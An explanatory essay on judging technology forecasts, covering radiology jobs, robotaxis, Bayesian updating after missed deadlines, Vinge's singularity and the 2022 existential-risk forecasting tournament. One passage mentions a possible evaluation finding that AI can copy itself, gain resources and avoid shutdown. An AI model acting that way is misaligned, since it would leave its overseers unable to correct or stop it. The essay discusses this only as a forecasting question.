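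Hinton's prediction was right by 2021 only if beating radiologists at single diseases is enough. By October 2026, AI had beaten most radiologists at reading abdominal CT scans in a research test, but it still had not beaten them on the hardest mixed cases or at reading every kind of scan in an ordinary hospital.

### Why hospitals hired more radiologists

The prediction about jobs is much easier to grade. A Yale study covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives these figures for the United States:

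| | 2010 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Practising radiologists | 34,328 | 38,306 (2022) |
| Radiologists per 100,000 people | 11.1 | 11.5 (2022) |
| Training places offered | 1,090 | 1,449 (2025) |

The number of practising radiologists kept growing after the study's data on them ended. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an economist who puts the increase over the past ten years at about 10%. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs. Mousa gives a lower 2025 average of $520,000, still more than 48% above the 2015 figure. Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026) reports that diagnostic radiology programmes offered 1,241 places in 2026, 31 more than the year before, and filled 97.6% of them.

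AI may still have reduced the demand for radiologists. Americans grew older and more of them gained health insurance, so hospitals might have hired even more radiologists without AI. But these figures show that any such reduction was too small to offset the rise in scans. Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

Radiologists have kept their jobs partly because they do more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. A reader of the article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If that is true, the law has protected their jobs more than the variety of their work has. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician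 does the final reading, and many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone.

The two explanations lead to different expectations because rules can change much faster than the content of a job. In Europe, the rules have begun to change. In September 2026 the German company Vara announced the first European certification for AI that can report mammograms as normal with no radiologist reading them. The certification covers only clearly normal images, and at least one radiologist still reads all the others. But most women who attend screening do not have cancer, so even this limited permission could spare radiologists a lot of reading.

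Hinton has corrected himself more than once. In May 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). In the June 2026 interview he called it "a bad prediction", explaining that doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper to read, and that he had pictured all radiologists as being like a former student of his who read scans all day and never talked to anyone. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

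### Whether to stop training radiologists

Hinton's advice required a decision in 2016 about people who would start work years later. US radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so someone who began in 2017 would qualify in 2022 at the earliest. Training programmes have about 1,100 places a year. If they had admitted nobody from 2017 to 2021, the country would now be short of another 5,500 radiologists, which is 14% of the 2022 workforce and more than its growth since 2010. Reopening the programmes in 2022 would have produced no new radiologists until 2027.

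This decision can go wrong if training stops and new radiologists turn out to be needed, or if it continues and they turn out not to be. Let *S* be the loss per trainee from stopping wrongly, *W* the loss per trainee from continuing wrongly, and *q* the probability that new radiologists will not be needed. The expected loss per trainee is (1 − *q*)*S* from stopping and *qW* from continuing, so stopping is better only if *q* is above the decision threshold, *S*/(*S* + *W*).

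Suppose we measure both losses in years of a doctor's time. Continuing wrongly wastes about five years of training, so *W* = 5, though the true figure is lower because trainees treat patients while they learn. If stopping wrongly leaves a post empty for ten years until later trainees fill it, *S* = 10 and the threshold is 10/15, or 67%. But the doctor who would have filled the post works in another specialty instead. If that work is half as valuable as the missing radiology, *S* falls to 5 and the threshold to 50%.

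Hinton was nearly certain that AI would outperform radiologists, but *q* is the probability that new radiologists will be unnecessary. For that to happen, AI has to read scans better than radiologists do, hospitals have to be able to use it without a doctor, and the time saved has to reduce the number of radiologists rather than increase the number of scans. Suppose the first condition has a 90% chance, and each of the others has a 50% chance if the earlier ones are met. Then *q* is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 22%, far below either threshold. If AI were certain to read scans better, *q* would still be only 25%. At 22%, stopping training would be right only if having one radiologist too many were more than three times as bad as having one too few.

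The two 50% figures are invented, but they don't depend on hindsight. Mousa reports that when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans, yet the hospital laid off no radiologists. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Clinics that adopted computer-aided reading of mammograms around 2000 did 20% more biopsies but didn't find more cancer. Anyone considering Hinton's advice in 2016 could have looked up both episodes, and the study of how radiologists spend their time.

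Hinton's own five-to-ten-year window also weakened the advice. If AI took over the whole job after five years, in 2021, someone who started training in 2017 would never have worked as a radiologist. If it took ten years, they would have practised for about four. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton now thinks he underestimated the time by about a factor of three, which would move the five-year date to 2031. By then the 2017 trainee would have worked for nine years during a shortage, so the training would hardly have been wasted. Programmes could also have reconsidered each year, risking only one year's intake at a time while they waited for better evidence.

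### Driverless cars and the meaning of "driverless"

Car companies made similar promises in the same years. In August 2016 Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services in 2021. Ford did not deliver one, and in 2022 it stopped funding Argo AI, the company developing its driving system.

General Motors told investors in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise did not begin charging for driverless rides in San Francisco until 2022. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on the taxi service in December 2024.

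Elon Musk made the most ambitious promise, saying in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla had none that year, and when it opened a small service in Austin in 2025, an employee rode in each car to monitor it.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That is enough driving to compare injuries but not deaths, because Americans have roughly one road death per 100 million miles, and human drivers would have had only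 about three over that distance.

Driverless cars still have trouble on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

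Suppose someone had predicted in 2015 that driverless cars would arrive by the end of 2020. The grade depends on what "arrive" means:

| What counts as arrival | End of 2020 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The public can ride without a driver in part of one city | Yes | Yes |
| The public can do so in several large cities | No | Yes |
| The rides include freeways | No | Paused |
| A car can drive itself anywhere a person could | No | No |

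The forecaster could point to the first row and claim success, while a critic could point to the last row and say the technology still hasn't arrived, and both would have the facts right. The companies' three promises all failed, and they are easier to grade because each specified a product or a number of cars.

### How far a missed date should lower the estimate

A missed date is evidence that a technology will never arrive, and the evidence is stronger the more firmly one expected the technology by that date. Suppose someone gives a technology a 90% chance of ever arriving and, if it does arrive, an 80% chance of arriving by the deadline. Of 100 such technologies, on average 72 arrive on time, 18 arrive late and 10 never arrive. A miss rules out the 72. Of the remaining 28, 18 will still arrive, so the probability that the technology ever arrives falls from 90% to 18/28, or about 64%.

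Now suppose that, if the technology arrives at all, it has only a 30% chance of meeting the deadline. Then 27 of the 100 arrive on time, 63 arrive late and 10 never arrive. After a missed deadline, the probability of eventual arrival is 63/73, or 86%. This person started with the same confidence in the technology but has much less reason to give it up, because they expected it to arrive late.

In general, let *p* be the prior chance that the technology ever arrives and *F* the chance, given that it does, of arrival by the deadline. A miss happens either because the technology never comes, with probability 1 − *p*, or because it comes late, with probability *p*(1 − *F*). These add up to 1 − *pF*. The new chance that the technology will arrive is therefore

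*p*(1 − *F*) / (1 − *pF*).

The same rule is simpler in odds. A miss multiplies the odds of arrival by 1 − *F*. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1, and with *F* = 0.8 they fall to 1.8 to 1, which is 64%. This makes it easy to work out the effect of several misses. Suppose that after each miss the forecaster sets a new deadline with the same *F* as before:

| | Before | After one miss | After two | After three |
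|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = 0.8 each time | 90% | 64% | 26% | 7% |
| *F* = 0.3 each time | 90% | 86% | 82% | 76% |

A forecaster who repeatedly sets confident deadlines and misses them should soon doubt that the technology is coming at all. Someone who has missed three deadlines and still gives the technology a 90% chance of arriving must either have been much less confident in those deadlines than they claimed or have other evidence that it is coming.

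The formula uses only the fact that the technology has not arrived, and there is often other evidence. Suppose progress like RADAR's is four times as likely if AI will eventually read nearly all scans as if it never will. That multiplies the odds by four, from 1.8 to 1 to 7.2 to 1, and brings the probability back up to 88%. The factor of four is invented, but the example shows how a forecaster can miss a date and still have good reason to expect the technology. Similarly, half a million rides a week would outweigh the broken promises of 2016 to 2019 for most people who doubted that driverless taxis would ever work.

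A missed date usually counts more against the forecaster's timetable than against the predicted direction. Suppose a listener trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives a technology a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date and one who gives it 30%. If the technology hasn't arrived by then, the listener should trust the second forecaster's timetable seven times as much as the first's, because the second gave that outcome a 70% chance and the first gave it 10%. Hinton's claim that he was wrong about timing but not direction is therefore reasonable given the evidence on image reading, but it is also a reason to give his next date less weight.

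If *p* = 1, the formula gives 1 after a miss for any *F* below 1. Someone who is certain that a technology will come can treat every missed date as a delay and remain just as certain. Only another kind of evidence could test the belief, which is the problem with predicting that a technology is inevitable without giving a date.

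## Vinge's singularity: testing inevitability without a date

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made two predictions about superhuman intelligence. The first was that it would arrive within a range of dates ending in 2030, so people can check it then. The second was that it will arrive sooner or later if it is possible at all, whatever governments do. A missed date can't refute the second prediction, but people can test the reasons for believing it.

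### Four routes and a window

Vinge thought superhuman intelligence could arise in four ways. Computers could become "awake", large computer networks could do so together with their users, people could be linked to computers so closely that they count as superhuman, or biological advances could improve the brain. The first three depend on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge based his dates largely on that trend.

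Vinge used "singularity" for what would follow the creation of smarter-than-human minds. These minds would design still smarter ones, at shorter and shorter intervals, until people could no longer predict or control events. The statistician I. J. Good had described this feedback in the 1960s and thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the twentieth century.

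Vinge expected the first superhuman intelligence within thirty years, which meant by 2023. But an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

These limits keep the deadline fixed, but the prediction still lacks a probability and a clear resolution criterion. In the newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. A grader could say that Vinge was right if superhuman mathematics is enough, but would have to wait if the prediction requires a machine that surpasses people at everything.

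### The argument that it will happen if it can

Vinge's undated claim is that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government in the world is terrified of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. The argument has three premises:

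1. People are able to build superhuman intelligence.
2. Those who build it, or move towards it, gain an advantage over rivals who don't.
3. No ban holds everywhere for as long as it would need to.

Vinge's premise about rivals applies to every advance leading to the final machine, as well as to the machine itself. A government that wanted to stop the singularity would therefore have to forbid improvements that were already making money.

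The premise about bans is less certain than it sounds, even though a single breach anywhere is enough to defeat a ban. Suppose ten countries could build the technology and each has a 95% chance of holding back for a century. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But countries copy one another's laws and fear the same dangers, so the chance could be much higher.

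A small yearly risk that a worldwide ban will fail is not enough to establish that it will fail "sooner or later", because that depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk favours Vinge. If the ban has a 2% chance of failing every year, it has a 13% chance of lasting a century and a 2% chance of lasting two. But if the yearly risk starts at 2% and halves every decade, as people come to take the ban for granted, the ban has about a 67% chance of lasting for ever. The risk could also rise as the technology gets cheaper.

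### Why waiting cannot refute it

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must rule out something that people could observe. "There are white ravens", with no limit of place or time, rules out nothing observable, because nobody can search the whole universe and all of history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as another example. "Someone will build a superhuman intelligence" has the same form, so one success would prove it, but no number of years without success could refute it. One such machine would refute the claim that nobody will ever build one, but nothing could prove that claim.

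Waiting can still lower the probability that the singularity will ever arrive, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose someone is 90% sure it will arrive and spreads the date evenly over the next thousand years. By the missed-date formula used for radiology and driverless cars, they would still be 89.7% sure after thirty years without it.

Popper allowed that a claim of existence can become testable as part of a larger theory. Chemists looked in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr worked out from his theory of the atom what some of its properties should be. That gave them something definite to look for, and the theory could have turned out wrong. Vinge's claim also follows from a theory about what is possible and how rivals behave, and people can check parts of it now.

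### Bostrom's condition

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasons that general progress in instruments and knowledge eventually makes even a neglected technology easy to develop with very little effort. On this view, research funding can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but not which ones eventually do. He compares this to a traveller whose position is hard to predict after one hour, but whose destination after five hours is known.

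Vinge's claim has no such condition. If a catastrophe permanently ended research before anyone built a superhuman intelligence, Vinge would be wrong and Bostrom's conjecture could still be true. Bostrom also says the conjecture could fail while research continues, either if a capability were consistent with physics but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort, or if people could develop it but never did.

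The conjecture is also only about capabilities, which Bostrom notes people may obtain and never use. If laboratories have the skills to clone a human being, for example, that capability counts as obtained even if nobody ever makes a cloned baby. Vinge's singularity, however, requires someone to build the machine and run it.

### Evidence that it is possible

An existing example is the simplest evidence that something is possible. People knew from birds that heavy objects could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. Where no example exists, Bostrom recommends using simulations and established physical laws to work out what a machine could do before anyone can build it. The engineer Eric Drexler calls this theoretical applied science.

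Human brains prove that matter can produce human intelligence, but not that a computer can, or that anything can be much more intelligent. Vinge cited a 1992 workshop where participants generally agreed that minds could exist in something other than living tissue, but disagreed about how powerful the brain is. Most thought computers would match its raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that the brain was far more powerful than it seemed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

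Vinge also described what people would see if the singularity were not coming. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. This test is useful because it has a date, although the singularity itself does not. Vinge's theory passed this test, because chipmakers found other ways to keep computing power growing after processor clock speeds leveled off in the mid-2000s.

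His other early signs are less useful. He expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs until it caused real technological unemployment, and radical ideas to spread ever faster. AI has moved into higher-level work, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists as image-reading software improved. Ideas do spread faster, but the internet would have caused that with or without a coming singularity. A predicted step is good evidence only if it would be less likely in a world where the final step never comes.

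### Inventors who arrive at the same time

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas asked whether inventions are inevitable, and listed inventions that several people had made independently. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined their list with similar ones, for a total of 1,546 cases.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, use such cases to argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. Their examples include the telephone, for which lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the same day in 1876, and the aluminium smelting process that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered separately in 1886. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate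 all work, and the essay ends with a job advertisement.

These cases are good evidence that others would have made Bell's and Hall's inventions without them, but much weaker evidence that people make every possible invention, because a list of inventions leaves out the ones nobody made. Suppose 1,000 inventions are possible and inventors succeed 1,000 times, each time making one of them at random. On average, about 264 will be invented more than once, 368 once, and 368 never. A historian could then list hundreds of simultaneous inventions even though more than a third of the possible ones had never been made. Another 1,000 successes would reduce the number never made to about 135, which fits Bostrom's conjecture, but only if inventors keep searching at random and nobody deliberately avoids certain inventions.

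The inventors also have to be independent. Hall and Héroult had never heard of each other's work, but they had learned the same chemistry. Barnett and his co-authors therefore add a better case, the Aztecs and the Spanish. After more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, money, the number zero and standing armies. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that convergence is common but not a law, since Mesoamericans put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built wide, straight roads.

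Even a valuable invention can go undeveloped for a long time. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Penicillin and the Mexican cart both arrived in the end, so these cases count against the claim that inventions follow quickly once they are possible, but not against the claim that they arrive eventually.

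AI companies are poor subjects for this test because they build on each other's work. Barnett and his co-authors estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. But Drago notes that Google published the design behind such models when it could have kept it secret, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. Different choices could have delayed GPT-4, though perhaps not for long.

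### Whether the incentive depends on who decides

Vinge's argument depends on the assumption that if one company or government refuses to build the technology, another will have much the same reason to go ahead. To test this, one can list everyone who could build the technology and work out what each would gain.

The research group AI Impacts did this for a form of geoengineering in which aircraft would release reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year:

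| Who might do it | What they would gain |
|---|---|
| Many countries together | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| One large country | About $10 billion a year, after costs |
| A coastal city | Probably less than from building flood defences |
| An oil company | Little or nothing, after costs |

The world as a whole has an enormous incentive, but anyone acting alone has a modest one or none. Opponents didn't have to overcome an incentive worth trillions of dollars, because nobody in a position to act stood to gain that much. By March 2023, nobody had carried out an outdoor experiment with this method. Researchers had tried to arrange two since 2010, but opposition from environmental groups helped stop both.

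AI is different because a company can sell it. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts expects builders to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. A company that gave up AI would lose its customers to a rival.

Grace objects that this incentive depends on what the builders believe. If a superhuman AI would probably destroy the world, including its makers, it is as useless to them as any other machine that only does harm, and they would build it only by mistake. Vinge assumed that people would keep competing even when they understood the threat. Which of them is right depends on whether a builder who came to share Grace's fear would stop, and whether someone less worried would then take over. Grace concedes that some builders may be committed to thinking the machine is safe.

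### Technologies that people have held back

United Nations University (2007) published a report on whether countries should ban reproductive cloning, which means producing a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Brendan Tobin, a barrister and co-author, warned that without a ban, human cloning was "just a matter of time". He went further in an interview with Leahy (2007), in *Reproductive Cloning Could Be "Inevitable"*, calling human clones "absolutely inevitable" and saying that they would probably be here soon. The forecast of "soon" had failed by the end of 2012 under the Bryce audit's rule that the word means within five years, but no such rule could be used to grade "inevitable", because the word implies no deadline.

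The ban Tobin wanted never came. *U.N. Divided* (Associated Press, 2005) reported that the UN General Assembly settled for a nonbinding resolution after governments had argued about a treaty for four years. More than 50 countries passed their own bans, but many others did not.

Meanwhile the technology improved. In *Human reproductive cloning*, the law professor Henry Greely (2020) notes that researchers cloned human embryos in 2013 and that a Chinese team announced the first cloned monkeys in 2018. The steps towards a cloned baby had happened in the expected order, but Greely knew of nobody who had used the new methods to try to produce one.

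Greely calls this a mystery. Stem cells made from skin had removed one medical reason to clone embryos, and gene editing had drawn attention away from cloning. He Jiankui's three-year prison sentence in China for editing the genes of human embryos that became babies may have frightened others. The risks were also high, since the monkey team needed about 80 embryos to get two live births. But some countries had no ban, and plenty of rich or ambitious people might have tried.

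Cloning is therefore evidence that people can leave a possible technology unused without a worldwide treaty. Barnett and his co-authors accept that it looks like a real counterexample, but reply that the incentives to clone people were weak. A country that did so would wait decades, perhaps centuries, for any competitive advantage, and cloning has been feasible for only about a generation. They think the best test is a technology with quick, large benefits and no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them.

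Nuclear power, another common example of restraint, supports Vinge in one respect. According to AI Impacts, American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned them altogether. But France kept building them. Restraint in some countries slows a technology and can keep it expensive, but it doesn't stop the technology everywhere.

| Technology | Who gets the benefit | How soon | Substitutes | Result |
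|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Mostly private clients | Decades or more for a country | Other ways to have children | No confirmed births |
| Geoengineering | Mostly other countries | Months to years | Emission cuts, flood defences | No outdoor experiments by March 2023 |
| Nuclear power | Partly the builder, partly the public | Years | Coal, gas and others | Built in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | The country that builds them | Immediately | None as powerful | Built by ten countries, one of which (South Africa) later dismantled them |

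Grace gives a longer list of valuable technologies that people have slowed down. For example, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than most people think. AI Impacts is more cautious. It found that testing Covid vaccines on deliberately infected volunteers could have saved thousands of lives and billions or even trillions of dollars, but it was unsure whether the vaccine companies would have received much of that benefit. This uncertainty about who gains is the group's biggest reason to doubt its own examples.

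The examples of failed restraint also have a weakness, because in each one a government was trying to stop an existing technology from spreading. Barnett and his co-authors cite Catholic monarchs who tried to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machines, and American limits on encryption, which collapsed within five years in the 1990s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than stopping its spread. Superhuman AI falls in between, because nobody has built a machine that surpasses people at everything, but many groups already have the skills and equipment for the earlier steps.

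Drago raises a more basic objection to the reply about weak incentives. If someone assumes that every technology people have held back must have offered too small an advantage, no example of restraint can count against the theory, which becomes as untestable as an undated forecast. The solution is to rate the advantage using the questions in the table before looking at whether people held the technology back. On those questions, AI resembles nuclear weapons more than cloning, since companies already sell it and it has few substitutes in the work it does best. A ban on superhuman AI would therefore face a harder test than the ban on cloning did.

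Enforcement would also be harder. AI Impacts points out that inspectors would soon notice someone building a nuclear power station, but might not be able to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. Restraint might also have to work better than it has for nuclear power, because a single powerful AI might endanger everyone, while the damage from one unsafe reactor is limited.

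### Possible, likely by default and unavoidable

People who call a technology inevitable may mean that it is possible, likely by default, or unavoidable. A technology is possible if there is some way to build it. It is likely by default if someone will probably build it unless others make an unusual effort to prevent that. It is unavoidable only if even the greatest realistic effort would fail to prevent it.

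The difference between the last two can decide a policy. Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of arriving by default and a 60% chance if governments do all they can to stop it. It is likely to arrive either way, but the governments' efforts would lower the chance by 35 percentage points. Anyone who calls the technology unavoidable would have to show that its chance of arriving despite those efforts is also close to 100%.

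The tests provide evidence for different premises of Vinge's argument:

| Test | People can build it | Rivals gain | No ban holds everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics or an existing example | Yes | No | No |
| Independent inventors | Yes, for the inventions they made | Partly, since several people had reason to try | No |
| A change of actors | No | Yes | Partly, since weak incentives make a ban easier |
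| Steps in the predicted order | Yes, up to the latest step | Partly, if people profit from each step | No |
| Restrained technologies | No | Partly | Yes, if the incentives are comparable |

The evidence that superhuman AI is possible is strong, and has grown stronger since AI began to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. Companies also have good reasons to keep improving AI, so superhuman AI is likely by default. The evidence that it is unavoidable is much weaker, because that depends on how well a determined worldwide effort to prevent it would work, and there is no close precedent. Kulveit adds in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity may become better at acting together, in which case past failures would be a poor guide.

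Even those who believe in inevitability think people have some control. Vinge thought people could influence how the singularity begins, Barnett and his co-authors accept that regulation may delay a technology, and Smith thinks governments could slow AI but not halt it completely. A fifty-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone alive today, but it would be consistent with all three views. It would refute only a claim with a date, such as that superhuman AI is unavoidable by 2050.

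## The 2022 forecasting tournament: base rates against expert judgement

People can also use dated forecasts to compare forecasters, if enough of them answer the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and about dozens of nearer-term events, including AI milestones.

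Some were experts on one of these threats. The others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments about matters such as foreign elections and the gold price. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it, while experts can draw on detailed knowledge of their field. The organisers hoped that each group would learn from the other.

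### Teams and prizes

80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with one of the organisers, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, so the two groups had to discuss their differences. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them.

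The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-range forecasts. It used a scoring rule that, like Brier's, rewards people for stating what they believe. Few people will think harder about a forecast for 2100 in return for a small payment that year, so participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and could earn money for getting that right.

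The institute had tested this substitute on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. The group that had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as the group paid according to the true outcome, and both did better than the group with no incentive. But the questions had short deadlines, so the experiment can't show that the method makes forecasts for 2100 more accurate.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 500 people applied to take part, and research assistants decided which of them had relevant expertise. Readers commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) noted from the full results that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement work on AI risk. The readers also noted that 51% of the experts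 dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their minds much if they had stayed.

### How far apart the groups stayed on AI

The table gives the median answers from AI experts and superforecasters. The figures on AGI and advanced AI come from Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
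|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists, by 2030 | 9% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 46% | 20.5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 87% | 74.8% |
| Median date for "advanced AI" | 2046 | 2060 |

The AGI question avoids a disputed definition by naming Bostrom as the judge, but participants then had to forecast his opinion as well as the technology. The "advanced AI" question instead requires a single system to meet four tests. It must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against a judge trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play.

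Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom question and nine the other, so their medians could easily have been different. Five AI experts also estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100. Their median during the tournament was 25%. When 23 AI experts answered the same question afterwards, their median was 5%. The superforecasters stayed at about 3%, so most of the gap between the two groups disappeared when more experts responded.

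The superforecasters' answers also depended on the wording. They gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would recognise AGI by 2050. When a question after the tournament described AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, they gave it only a 13% chance by 2070.

The groups agreed that the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids by 2100 was about 0.004%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) notes that they gave similar answers wherever there was clear past data, for instance on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed about events that had never happened, which have no obvious base rate.

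Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, especially on questions too distant for a wrong answer to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, complained that the organisers spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

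The institute tested that complaint by bringing together people who were worried about AI and people who were not, and having them discuss only AI, for perhaps 50 to 100 hours each. The two groups began about 25 percentage points apart on the risk by 2100 and barely converged. But the sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of an AI disaster in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI would become dangerous.

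The two sides also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and settle their disagreement. They expected the best one to narrow the 25-point gap between them by only about one point. One candidate was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance, and such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A single person with those numbers would lower the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.091% after a negative result, which the sceptics thought almost certain.

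### The questions that have resolved

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI achieved:

| Milestone | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
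| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters did so by more. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields, experts had expected faster progress than superforecasters did. The AI experts may have been more accurate because specialists are optimistic about their own subject and AI happened to advance quickly.

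Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

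We also can't use the scores to decide whom to believe about the distant future, because participants who did well on the short-range questions were no more or less worried about long-term risks than those who did badly.

### Why predicting no change scores well

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. In Sempere's example of a yearly 2% risk of catastrophe, a forecaster who says 0% scores better than one who says 2% in every year without a catastrophe, but those years are weak evidence about which forecaster is right. If the true risk is 2%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 82% (0.98¹⁰). After ten such years, someone who initially trusted both forecasters equally should favour the one who says 0% by only 1.2 to 1, and a single catastrophe would then prove that forecaster wrong.

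Similarly, anyone who predicted each year that no AI would reach gold at the Olympiad was right until July 2025.

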